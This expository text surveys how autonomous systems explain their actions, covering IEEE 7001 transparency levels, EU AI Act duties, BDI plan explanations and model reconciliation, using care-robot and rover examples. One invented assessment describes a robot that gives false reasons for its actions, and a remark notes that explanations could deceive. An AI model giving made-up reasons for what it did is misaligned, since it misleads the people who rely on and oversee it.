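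The next step is to write down their questions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, use the example of a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste. It takes radiation readings at a series of waypoints and must keep a set distance from the steel drums. People might ask it, or a care robot, several kinds of question:

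- **Why did you do that?** This concerns something the system has done, and people often ask it as a contrastive question. If the rover turns away from waypoint B and drives to C, its operator may ask why it went to C instead of B. The answer is that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B.
- **Why didn't you do that?** This concerns an omission. A resident might ask why the care robot did not come when she rang.
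- **Why can't you do that?** A nuclear inspector might name a point that is too close to a drum. The answer should name the rule that forbids the rover to go there, so the inspector can check that it respects the rule without sending it anywhere dangerous.
- **What would you do if…?** A resident might ask what the robot would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. The answers help her to predict what it will do.

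What counts as an explanation depends on which alternatives the person asking has in mind. Rosenfeld and Richardson summarise the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation always answers a question, spoken or not, about why one possibility happened and not certain others. Suppose a care robot brings a resident a glass of water at ten o'clock. If she asks why it brought water and not tea, the answer may be that it isn't allowed to carry hot drinks. If she asks why it came at ten and not when she rang, the answer may be that it was charging. If the developer stores only one reason for each action, the robot can answer at most one of these questions, so it also needs to record the alternatives it rejected.

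Questions about what a system can't do or would do are harder, because no record contains the answer. The system has to work it out without acting, and the methods for this depend on how it makes decisions.

Developers should ask people what questions they have instead of guessing. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend consulting representative samples of everyone whose trust depends on the explanations. In an earlier study, some of these researchers gave 16 people scenarios from safety-critical nuclear work and asked what information they would want. This is a sensible way to find out what people ask, but 16 people are too few to show how common each question is. Consultation in a nursing home would also have to include residents with dementia, because their carers may not be able to predict their questions.

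### How much detail, and how quickly

An explanation doesn't have to be complete. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a program that scores the similarity of two pictures using a method most people couldn't follow. Showing the user both pictures may be enough, because the user can then judge the similarity directly. This fits the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view of explanation as communication, in which how much needs explaining depends on who is asking.

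The right amount of detail also depends on how long the person will spend on the explanation. A lawyer checking whether a decision was legal may study the system's workings for days, while a regular user usually benefits more from a short, relevant answer. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much information can delay operators' decisions even when nothing has gone wrong.

In an emergency, listening to an explanation takes time that someone could use to prevent harm. Suppose a carer hears a cry and finds the care robot blocking a doorway. She asks why it has stopped. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 40-word answer about cameras, confidence scores and safety rules takes 16 seconds. "Someone is on the floor behind me" takes less than three and gives her the one fact she needs to decide what to do next.

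The short answer leaves out details that the carer might want later. For example, the robot may have assigned only a 70% probability to the shape on the floor being a person. The specification should therefore require the system to save such details. In the moment, the system should report whatever would change the listener's next action, or sound an alarm if there isn't time for even a sentence.

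Explanations can come before, during or after a task. People who need reasons to accept a recommendation need them beforehand. Rosenfeld and Richardson suggest explaining during the task if the aim is to build trust, especially when the agent makes a mistake. Legal checks may happen before an action, to prevent an unlawful one, or afterwards, to establish who is at fault.

A good requirement covers all of this in testable terms. For the care robot, one might be: "When the resident asks about an action in the last ten minutes, the robot starts to answer within two seconds, uses at most 25 words and names the consideration that decided the action." A tester can check the time limit and the length with just a stopwatch and a transcript, but has to know what actually caused the action to check that the robot named the right consideration.

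### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, the engineering society's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, gives developers a common scale for such requirements. IEEE published it in March 2022 and offers it for free. It covers systems such as care robots, automated vehicles, chatbots and medical diagnosis programs. Its definition of an autonomous system allows for varying degrees of human intervention, so it also covers systems that people supervise closely. According to IEEE, the standard sets out testable levels of transparency but doesn't include guidance on how to design systems that reach them.

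*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by members of the group that wrote the draft standard, explains the draft's structure. It defines transparency as an honest transfer of information from the system or its designers. The information must be relevant to the causes of what the system did and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

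The standard distinguishes five groups of people, and each has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

- **Users** need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why.
- **The general public and bystanders** should know that they are dealing with a machine. At level 1 the system identifies itself as one, and at level 2 people can also see where its sensors are and find out what data it stores.
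- **Certification agencies** need documents on how the maker checked that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. In one of Winfield and colleagues' examples, level 3 adds a simulation of the robot. Higher levels may require source code and details of the training data.
- **Accident investigators** need records. For a robot, level 1 is a recording of its surroundings, and level 2 is a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, in a format that follows an existing standard. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.
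- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need evidence about the company as well as the machine. Level 1 is certified quality management, level 2 an assessment of ethical risks, level 3 a process of ethical governance and level 4 a complete audit trail for all three.

The levels for users matter most for explanation. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) give the wording from an August 2021 draft, which they say did not change significantly for their purposes before publication. The care robot examples are invented.

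| Level | What the user must get | What it could mean for a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | The resident has to guess |
| 1 | Accessible information on typical scenarios and how the system works in general | A manual with a page on what the robot does at night |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation in which carers try out commands |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" |
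| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation | An answer to "What would you do if I fell?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A commentary that becomes simpler when the resident seems confused |

A robot can reach one level for users without reaching the levels below it, for example if its designer offers a simulation instead of a manual. For investigators, each level includes the previous ones. The five scales are independent, so averaging them would be meaningless. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a product "complies with P7001". Buyers should therefore ask for the result on each of the five scales.

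None of the levels for users covers specifically the inspector's question about what a system can't do, so a developer who wants it answered has to add it to the specification separately.

An assessor tests a level by checking whether the required feature is demonstrably present. This is simpler for a data logger than for an explanation. A function that makes up plausible reasons would violate the standard's definition, which requires honest information, but it would still pass if the assessor only checked that it answers. Language models have made this problem worse because they can produce a fluent answer to almost any "why" question, whether or not the answer is true.

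Schor and colleagues found that practitioners also had doubts about the standard's user levels. In late 2021, they surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. They showed each interviewee one of the first three levels and one of two scenarios from the standard, on credit scoring or video moderation. The standard recommends all three levels in both scenarios, but only four interviewees found their level appropriate without conditions. One interviewee wanted an explanation of a refused loan to include what the applicant could do next. The levels are meant to be testable, but another interviewee couldn't tell whether he had provided "accessible information" without knowing who the users were.

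The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels. Winfield and colleagues considered interactive training material (level 2) feasible with existing technology, and answers to users' questions (levels 3 and 4) beyond the state of the art in robotics. Yet half the respondents rated level 2 difficult to provide, compared with just over a third for level 3 and slightly more for level 4. They may have been thinking of the time needed to produce good training material, and lack of time was the obstacle they mentioned most often. The sample was small, and most interviewees worked in France. The systems they described were mostly software, so the results may not apply to robots. The researchers also did not ask users whether the levels would help them.

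### Specification and assessment

Developers can use the levels to write two documents. A *system transparency specification* states, before or during design, which levels a planned system must reach and why. A *system transparency assessment* states which levels an existing system does reach, and on what evidence. By comparing the two, a developer can see where the system falls short of its specification.

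Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with a fictional company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company requires levels 1 and 2 for users but not the question-answering functions, because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. Recording why the cleaner doesn't need a higher level lets people challenge that choice if the design changes. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with a fictional robot teddy bear. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that the toy kept no log of events, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate, so they assume that its maker has added one.

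Winfield and colleagues recommend basing the required levels on an assessment of ethical risks, with higher levels for systems that can do more harm. The following invented example concerns the nursing home's care robot from the comparison of definitions.

| Group | Required | Assessed | Gap | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (resident and carers) | 1, 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | Its answers about past actions are unreliable, and it can't answer "what if" questions | Take answers from recorded reasons, and add tested answers on falls, missed medicine and fire alarms |
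| Public (visitors and other residents) | 2 | 1 | It introduces itself as a robot, but nobody can tell where its cameras are or what they store | Mark the cameras and put up a notice about the data |
| Certification agencies | 3 | 2 | They have documents but no model of the robot to test | Supply a simulation |
| Accident investigators | 4 | 2 | The log has sensor readings, commands and movements, but no decisions or reasons | Log each high-level decision with its reasons, in a standard format |
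| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 3 | 2 | The maker assessed the ethical risks once, and nobody is responsible for revisiting them | Set up a review whenever the software or the robot's tasks change |

The robot has a function that answers "Why did you just do that?", but the assessor doesn't award level 3 for it. The assessor compared the robot's answers with its sensor log in 20 trials. In three of them, the robot said it had acted because a corridor was blocked, but the log showed that the corridor was clear. The other 17 answers were consistent with the log, but that doesn't prove they were true, because the log doesn't record the robot's reasons for acting.

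The robot reaches level 2 for users, although nobody required it, because the maker had already built a simulation to train carers. This doesn't make up for the missing levels, because a resident with dementia can't be expected to remember a training session and may well ask the robot what it is doing in her room. The specification leaves out level 5 because continuous commentary could confuse or tire her.

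The gaps are connected, so the maker should start with the log. Once the robot records the reasons for its decisions, that record can be used both by investigators and to answer the resident. The standard format may be harder to arrange. When Winfield and colleagues wrote, no data-logging standard existed for robots in general, so the maker would have to check whether a suitable one has appeared since. If it hasn't, the robot can't reach level 3 or 4 for investigators, however good its log is.

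A fuller log also puts privacy at risk, because the robot works in people's bedrooms. Winfield and colleagues mention a similar problem with the teddy bear, whose explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it. The care robot's maker would have to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it, and state both in the notice for visitors.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

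IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. The EU AI Act is binding, but its main requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it professionally. Here the robot's maker would be the provider and the nursing home would be the deployer.

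- **Article 12, record-keeping.** Providers must build high-risk systems so that they automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 13, transparency.** Providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They also have to supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight.
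- **Article 14, human oversight.** Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks and its autonomy. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, disregard its output and stop it. Deployers have to assign competent people to the job.
- **Article 86, explanation of individual decisions.** This binds deployers. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand an explanation. It must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

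The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). As of early October 2026, Articles 12, 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to products.

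The start date for Article 86 is less clear, because the article is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems and its original date was 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, so people will probably find it hard to use before the classification rules apply.

Working in a nursing home doesn't by itself make the care robot an Annex III system. It could be high-risk as a product, for instance if it is a medical device that an outside body has to certify, and its maker would then have until August 2028 to comply with Articles 12 to 14. The resident would still have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which doesn't cover products that are high-risk only under Annex I. She might have that right against a public authority that used an AI system to decide whether she was entitled to care.

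Even for an Annex III system, it is unclear how Article 86 applies to an action that nobody approved. The article concerns decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of a system's output, so a deployer whose software acts by itself could argue that the deployer took no decision. A court might well reject that argument, since the deployer chose to let the software act.

Articles 12 and 13 also require less than the specification in the example. Article 12 requires a log of events but doesn't expressly require the reasons for decisions, so the robot's existing log might be enough. Article 13 requires that information be given to the nursing home, but it doesn't require the robot to answer the resident. Article 14 could be harder to satisfy. The carer can use her phone to stop the robot but will usually learn of a mistake too late, so the nursing home would struggle to show that her oversight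 is effective.

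## Building explanations for systems that reason with goals and plans

The nursing home's care robot fell short of its specification largely because its log included no reasons for its actions. Reasons are easiest to add if the robot's software chooses actions by comparing explicit goals, facts and plans. The program then already contains the reasons, and the developer only has to save them and put them into words. Software that has learned its behaviour from data usually contains no such reasons, so it needs other methods.

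### Explainable agency

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) defines "explainable agency" as an agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Its main example is a military robot that plans and carries out a mission with little or no human contact, then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. The robot starts with objectives and background knowledge. It must produce records of the decisions it made while planning and acting, a summary of what it did, and answers to questions about specific choices.

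According to Langley and colleagues, this takes four abilities:

- The agent can explain how it made its plan, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose one of them.
- It can report what it did, in more or less detail as required.
- It can explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and discuss what it would have done in other situations.
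- It can express all this in terms people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

An agent with these abilities needs an *episodic memory*, a record of the situations it was in, the options it considered and its reasons for choosing between them. It also needs a way to find the relevant part of that record when somebody asks a question. The rejected options are easy to overlook because the agent no longer needs them once it has chosen.

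In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities, although they thought most of the necessary technology existed. They expected explaining decisions after a long mission to be far harder than explaining a single recommendation. A robot that has patrolled for two hours has made many decisions, and the reason for the last one may be something that happened in the first ten minutes.

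### How a BDI agent selects a plan

Much of the research on this problem uses BDI agents, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. It defines desires as the agent's long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is pursuing now. In a robot, the agent is usually a layer above a separate control system. The agent might decide where to go while the control system keeps the wheels turning at the right speed.

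Programmers normally write the agent's plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger (the event that makes it relevant), a context (the conditions under which the agent may use it) and a body (the steps to carry out). Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, use the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. The request triggers a plan that gives the robot the goal of getting the owner a beer. This new goal then triggers five other plans, listed here in the program's order:

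| Context | Body |
|---|---|
| The robot is at the fridge, there is beer in it, and the robot isn't carrying one | Open the fridge and take a beer |
| The robot isn't at the fridge | Move towards the fridge |
| The robot is at the fridge and there is no beer in it | Order beer online |
| The robot is carrying a beer and isn't with the owner | Move towards the owner |
| The robot is carrying a beer and is with the owner | Hand it over |

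In each cycle, the agent takes an event, such as a new goal or a change in its beliefs, and collects the plans with that trigger. It discards any whose context conflicts with its beliefs, adopts one of the remaining plans as an intention, and carries out the next step. It then repeats the cycle with its updated beliefs. In Davies and Esfandiari's example, the robot starts away from the fridge, so it goes there, finds the fridge empty, and orders more beer.

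Sometimes the contexts of more than one plan hold. Once the robot has left the fridge with a beer, it could use the plan for going to the fridge or the one for going to the owner, so the program needs a rule to choose between them. If the rule is to take the first suitable plan on the list, the robot will return to the fridge still holding the beer. The owner would learn little from an explanation that listed only the conditions for going to the fridge, because the conditions for going to the owner also held.

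### From an action back to its reasons

Suppose the owner asks why the robot ordered beer. A program that builds explanations, called an explainer, can work backwards through the robot's log.

1. **Find the action.** If the log shows that the robot never ordered beer, the explainer says so and stops.
2. **Find the plan behind it.** The log may link the two directly. If not, the explainer looks for the most recent plan that the robot selected for the same intention.
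3. **Find the trigger.** Here it was the new goal of getting the owner a beer.
4. **Read off the conditions that held.** The robot was at the fridge and there was no beer in it.
5. **Follow the goal upwards.** The robot had adopted it because the owner asked for a beer.
6. **Put the result into words.** "You asked for a beer and the fridge was empty."

To answer a contrastive question, such as why the robot ordered beer instead of taking one from the fridge, Davies and Esfandiari's method searches the robot's plans for one that would have produced the alternative. If it finds several, it chooses the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan the robot used. It then lists the conditions that only the alternative plan required and looks in the log for the last event that made each of them false.

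In the beer example, the important condition is that there is beer in the fridge. The log shows that the robot stopped believing this when it reached the fridge. The alternative plan also required that the robot wasn't already carrying a beer, but that condition was met, so it can't explain why the robot didn't use that plan. The answer is therefore that the robot found no beer in the fridge, and someone who doubts this can check the camera images from that moment.

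The method assumes that at least one condition of the alternative plan was false. It can't explain why the robot returned to the fridge with a beer, because both plans were available. It also looks only at the conditions of the two plans it compares, though the decisive event may have come earlier, when the robot adopted one goal instead of another. Davies and Esfandiari leave such cases for future work. They tested the method on logs from three scenarios. These tests can show that it finds the right event, but not that owners find the answer helpful.

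Sometimes a person doesn't know which alternative to ask about. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) let the person and the explainer take turns revealing what each thinks happened, to find where their accounts differ. The person can decide how far back to go, but Davies and Esfandiari object that the person may have to ask a long series of "why" questions before reaching the decisive event.

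### Choices that depend on preferences

When several options are available, an explanation also has to include why the agent ranked one above the others. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues summarise a method they published in 2021 for doing this. They follow the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their own choices by their desires, beliefs and "valuings", his term for what they like or dislike about an action or its result.

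In their example, a visitor to a university wants coffee. The kitchen has a free machine that makes bad coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague called Ann has good free coffee in her office, but only when she is in. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. An agent acting for the visitor would arrange this as a tree, with "get coffee" at the top and the three options beneath it. Each option has a condition, a set of steps, and ratings for quality, cost and distance.

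To explain an action, the algorithm looks through the parts of the tree that could have influenced it and collects several kinds of reason:

- the conditions that made the action possible ("I had money")
- the conditions that ruled out other options ("Ann was not in her office")
- the options that were available but ranked lower ("I prefer shop coffee to kitchen coffee")
- the goal, and any later step that the action prepared for ("I needed to pay in order to get the coffee")
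- the options that the agent had already tried without success ("I went to Ann's office but she had left").

Winikoff and colleagues asked people which of these reasons they wanted to hear. In one survey, 109 people recruited online ranked five explanations of the coffee choice. They preferred the one that combined preferences with beliefs and the one that compared the options in concrete terms, such as better coffee than the kitchen's at a lower price than the shop's. The vague claim that this was the best coffee available usually ranked last. In a second survey, about a software personal assistant, people preferred explanations that included preferences, beliefs and goals, but not ones that also mentioned later steps. Including preferences was most strongly associated with a high ranking.

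These results show which explanations people like to read for everyday choices, but not that those explanations help anyone predict what an agent will do, which matters more for warranted trust. An explanation that cites preferences is faithful only if the agent used those preferences to choose. If a developer added ratings to a finished robot just to make its answers sound more natural, the robot would give plausible reasons that had no effect on its behaviour.

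### A detour and a refusal in the nuclear store

Luckcuck and colleagues' rover has to explain why it took a detour and why it can't enter a forbidden area. Their design puts a BDI agent and an explainer together in a unit called the central executive, which receives all the rover's information. Other components may communicate directly to avoid bottlenecks, but they must send the central executive the same information at the same time. The design restricts machine learning to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images.

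When the operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the explainer retrieves the rule against collisions and the agent's belief that there was an obstacle on the way to B. It can also show the operator a picture of the obstacle.

The picture is useful because the rover's belief could be false. If the camera software misclassified a shadow as a box, the explanation "the rover turned away because it detected an obstacle" would still be faithful, since that belief caused the detour. But without the picture, the operator would not know to check the camera instead of sending someone to clear the aisle.

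When an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the explainer gives the agent that instruction as a dry run. The agent tries to select a plan as usual and fails, and the explainer reports that the agent's map puts X closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go. Engineers would probably have to modify an existing agent so that the explainer could start the dry run and see which condition failed. They could then check each safety rule in simulation before connecting the software to the rover.

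A dry run tests whether the agent would *choose* to break a rule, given what it believes at the time. If the map shows a drum two metres from its true position, the agent may accept a waypoint that is dangerously close, and the dry run will not reveal the error. The rover could also skid towards a drum that its agent had correctly decided to avoid. The inspector would have to check the map and the brakes by other means.

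Luckcuck and colleagues describe their work as a vision paper and leave building the system for later. Their example shows how the design is meant to work, but they report no trial in which a rover produced these answers or an operator used them.

### Correcting the other person's assumptions

The methods so far start from the agent's reasons, but *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from what the person has got wrong. A sensible plan can look foolish to someone with mistaken assumptions about the robot's surroundings, its goal or what its actions do. The explanation should correct only as many of these mistakes as necessary.

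They represent the robot's assumptions as a model, M<sub>R</sub>, and the person's as another model, M<sub>H</sub>. Each contains the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of every action. Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π in a model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when it is the cheapest in the robot's model but not in the person's:

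C(π, M<sub>R</sub>) = C\*(M<sub>R</sub>), but C(π, M<sub>H</sub>) > C\*(M<sub>H</sub>).

An explanation is a set of corrections that bring the person's model closer to the robot's. It is *complete* if no plan has a lower cost than π in the corrected model M′, that is, if C(π, M′) = C\*(M′). The shortest complete explanation has the fewest corrections.

Suppose the care robot is taking clean linen from the laundry to a bedroom. It compares three possible routes by how many minutes each takes.

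| Route | Carer's model | Robot's model | Carer's model after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Courtyard | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Upper floor, by lift | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The robot goes through the courtyard, and the carer wonders why it didn't use the main corridor. Her model differs from the robot's in two ways, because she doesn't know that a bed is blocking the corridor or that the lift is slow today. The robot only needs to tell her about the bed, since that makes the courtyard the quickest route in her model too, at five minutes against eight. Telling her only about the lift wouldn't be enough, because she would still expect the robot to use the corridor.

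A second carer believes the lift route takes only four minutes. If the robot told him just about the bed, he would ask why it hadn't taken the lift, so he needs both facts. The same plan needs a longer explanation for him than for his colleague.

To find the shortest explanation, the software can try single corrections to the person's model, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. This is slow because the software must find the optimal plan again for each set of corrections. In one problem about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues' search took about 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. The search also shortens some explanations more than others. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, two or three corrections were enough, but in delivery problems with five differences, the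 shortest explanation needed four or all five.

A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before moving, because it might otherwise topple over. A person who doesn't know this is puzzled when the robot tucks in its arm, until they are told that it must do so before moving. But if they later learn that it must also crouch, the plan looks wrong again, because it has no separate crouching step and they were never told that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. The researchers define a longer kind of explanation that no further correction can undo, but it took much longer to compute in most of their test problems.

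The method assumes that the robot has the person's model in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the software can. The experiments did not test the explanations on people, and the researchers made the "human" models by deleting random parts of the robot's. A real carer's assumptions have to be guessed or learned, and a bad guess could produce an answer that doesn't address what puzzles her.

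*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) deals with this uncertainty by looking for the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in every model the person might have. Such a set always exists, since the robot could list every difference. But the explanation may be longer when the robot knows less about the person. If it can't tell which of the two carers is asking, it has to mention both the bed and the lift.

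Another limitation is that an explanation may not be faithful to how the software chose its plan. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model because otherwise, as Chakraborti and colleagues note, the robot could deceive people with explanations that are false in that model. But the method shows only that the plan is the best one available. Suppose a programmer had fixed the courtyard as the robot's permanent route. The blocked corridor would still make the courtyard the quickest route, so the robot could give the same explanation, and the carer would wrongly expect it to use the corridor once someone had moved the bed.

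### Training agents that explain themselves

Military trainers needed such explanations long before Langley and colleagues named the problem. Trainees who practise against or alongside simulated people can learn more if they find out why those people acted as they did. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that explained the behaviour of a simulated fighter pilot. Real pilots have a debriefing after each mission, and Debrief let users question the simulated pilot in a similar way.

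The user first asked for a summary of the mission and then selected a statement in it to ask about. They could ask, for example, why the pilot had started using its weapons. Debrief listed the factors behind the decision and reported that, in slightly different circumstances, the pilot might have flown closer to the other aircraft. The user could then ask why the rules of engagement had allowed an attack. Debrief answered that the aircraft was known to be hostile, the pilot had identified it electronically, and a surveillance plane had confirmed this.

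Debrief found these factors by experiment. It reconstructed the situation in which the pilot had made the decision, disconnected the decision-making software from the flight simulator, and reran the decision with a different fact removed each time. If the software then chose something else, the missing fact had mattered. Explaining the weapons decision took seven runs. Debrief also stored what it had learned, so it needed fewer runs to explain similar decisions later.

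The rover's dry run applies much the same idea to an action that hasn't happened. Rerunning a decision without a fact is good evidence of whether an explanation citing that fact is faithful, because it tests whether the fact made a difference. But removing facts one at a time can miss causes. If either of two facts would have been enough to justify firing, removing one leaves the decision unchanged, so neither appears to matter.

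van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe a similar feature in Full Spectrum Command, a training game for the US Army. The player commands an infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. When reviewing the mission afterwards, the player can click on any soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what its platoon is doing. A timeline marks important events, so the player and instructor can go straight to them.

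The explanations had to connect a soldier's behaviour with the player's orders. The game divides an order to clear a building into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. It then divides the assault by floor and by room, and assigns a group of soldiers to each task. The player sees only the result, so van Lent and colleagues worried that players would feel their orders had no effect, or would blame the software for failures their own orders had caused.

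Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) applied BDI explanations to virtual characters in training scenarios. For instance, if a virtual firefighter ignores an order, the trainee needs to know whether it misunderstood, and they should speak more clearly, or refused, and they should perhaps give a safer order. Harbers and colleagues asked 20 trainees which of four ways of generating explanations were most useful. In this line of research, instructors, experts and novices generally preferred to hear both the belief that triggered an action and the goal it served. A firefighter might say that it is fetching a ladder because someone is trapped upstairs and it wants to get them out.

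In Winikoff and colleagues' coffee survey, people ranked this combination of goal and belief below the two best explanations, both of which mentioned preferences. The tasks may account for the difference. A firefighter following a procedure often has only one acceptable action, so preferences explain little, whereas the visitor has to choose between three kinds of coffee.

Luckcuck and colleagues cite two other small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal. For some actions, mentioning the condition that had made them possible was more helpful. The researchers in the larger study thought that people might have preferred the goal-based explanations simply because they were longer and more detailed. Probably no single format suits every action, so developers should test several with the people who will use the system.

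### Too much detail

An algorithm that collects every relevant reason can easily produce more than anyone wants to hear. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, returns to the coffee example and asks why the agent fetched its own staff card. The full answer has six parts:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
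- It preferred using its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the only relevant reasons are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. The others explain why it went to the kitchen at all, which it would have done with either card. Winikoff's method finds the point in the tree where the two courses of action separate and leaves out any reason that applies equally to both. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, this made explanations significantly shorter. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the method keeps every reason relevant to any possible alternative, so the explanation can become long again.

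Winikoff also tested the explanations on people. He found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive answers and that these led to more trust and a stronger feeling of understanding. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none, so a complete answer isn't always the safe choice. However, Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that explanations with only one factor, which some earlier researchers had used, are too short.

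### Explanations that only programmers can use

The simplest way to explain a decision is to print the log. For the household robot, the relevant entries would show that it removed the belief "available(beer,fridge)" and then selected plan p5. Its programmer could see exactly what happened from these entries, but its owner would understand little. Earlier researchers called such unprocessed reasoning traces "naïve explanations", according to Rosenfeld and Richardson, who consider them better suited to finding bugs. Luckcuck and colleagues have similar reservations about two methods for explaining BDI agents that rely on debugging tools.

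Johnson had already rejected this approach in 1994, arguing that explanations based on lists of rules contained too many details of the program and too little about the field or the reasons for the system's design. The simulated pilot's software applied more than 6,000 rules in a typical mission. Debrief tested which facts about the situation mattered, so it could leave the individual rules out of its answers.

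But an explanation without program code may still be full of jargon. One of Debrief's answers included the statement "ROE was achieved", where ROE stands for rules of engagement. A pilot would understand that, but few other people would. Someone has to translate each belief and goal into words that the listener uses, and a resident, a carer and an engineer may each need a different translation. If the programmer's categories don't match anything the listener thinks about, better wording won't help. For example, the robot may record only that it was in "mode 3", and not what situation that mode is for.

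### Parts of the system that the explainer can't see

Luckcuck and colleagues warn that it is difficult to explain the behaviour of any part that works entirely separately from the components that make decisions and produce explanations. Suppose the rover's motor controller has its own emergency stop, which cuts the power when a wheel jams. If the controller doesn't report this, the agent can detect only that the rover has stopped moving. The explainer can report where the rover was going, but not why it stopped. It would be worse if the explainer gave the most recent recorded reason instead and attributed the stop to an obstacle detected a minute earlier.

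Full Spectrum Command has a similar division. One part of its software makes soldiers react immediately, such as by taking cover or returning fire, and passes only some events to the part that manages the platoon's tasks. An explainer that used only the tasks could report that a soldier was clearing a room but not explain why it had suddenly dropped to the floor. Sending the explainer a copy of every message, as in the rover's design, would solve this in principle. An engineer could test it by triggering each reflex and asking the robot what had just happened.

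Even complete routing wouldn't make everything visible. The rover's log can show that the agent received a report of an obstacle, believed it and changed course. But if the report came from a neural network in the camera software, the log doesn't show how the network produced it. The operator can learn from the explainer that the rover turned away because it detected a box, but not why the network mistook a shadow for one.

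## Obtaining explanations from learned controllers and language-model agents

When a learned system chooses a robot's actions as well as recognising objects for it, the robot's decisions become hard to explain. The learned controller selects an action through a calculation that no programmer wrote, whereas a BDI agent selects a plan whose conditions a programmer wrote down.

### What a learned policy stores

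A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation a system may face. In reinforcement learning, a training program produces the policy. Developers define a *reward*, a number that is high for good results and low for bad ones, and the program adjusts the policy so that its actions earn as much reward as possible over time. The policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers.

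Suppose a delivery drone's learned policy is a neural network. Several times a second, the network takes in the drone's position, speed, battery charge and camera picture, and calculates a score for each direction in which the drone could turn. The drone then turns in the highest-scoring direction. A developer could save every number in the calculation and repeat it exactly, but none of them would be labelled "because there are people below". Flying over people lowered the reward during training, so the training program changed the network until the drone did it less often, without recording the reason in the network.

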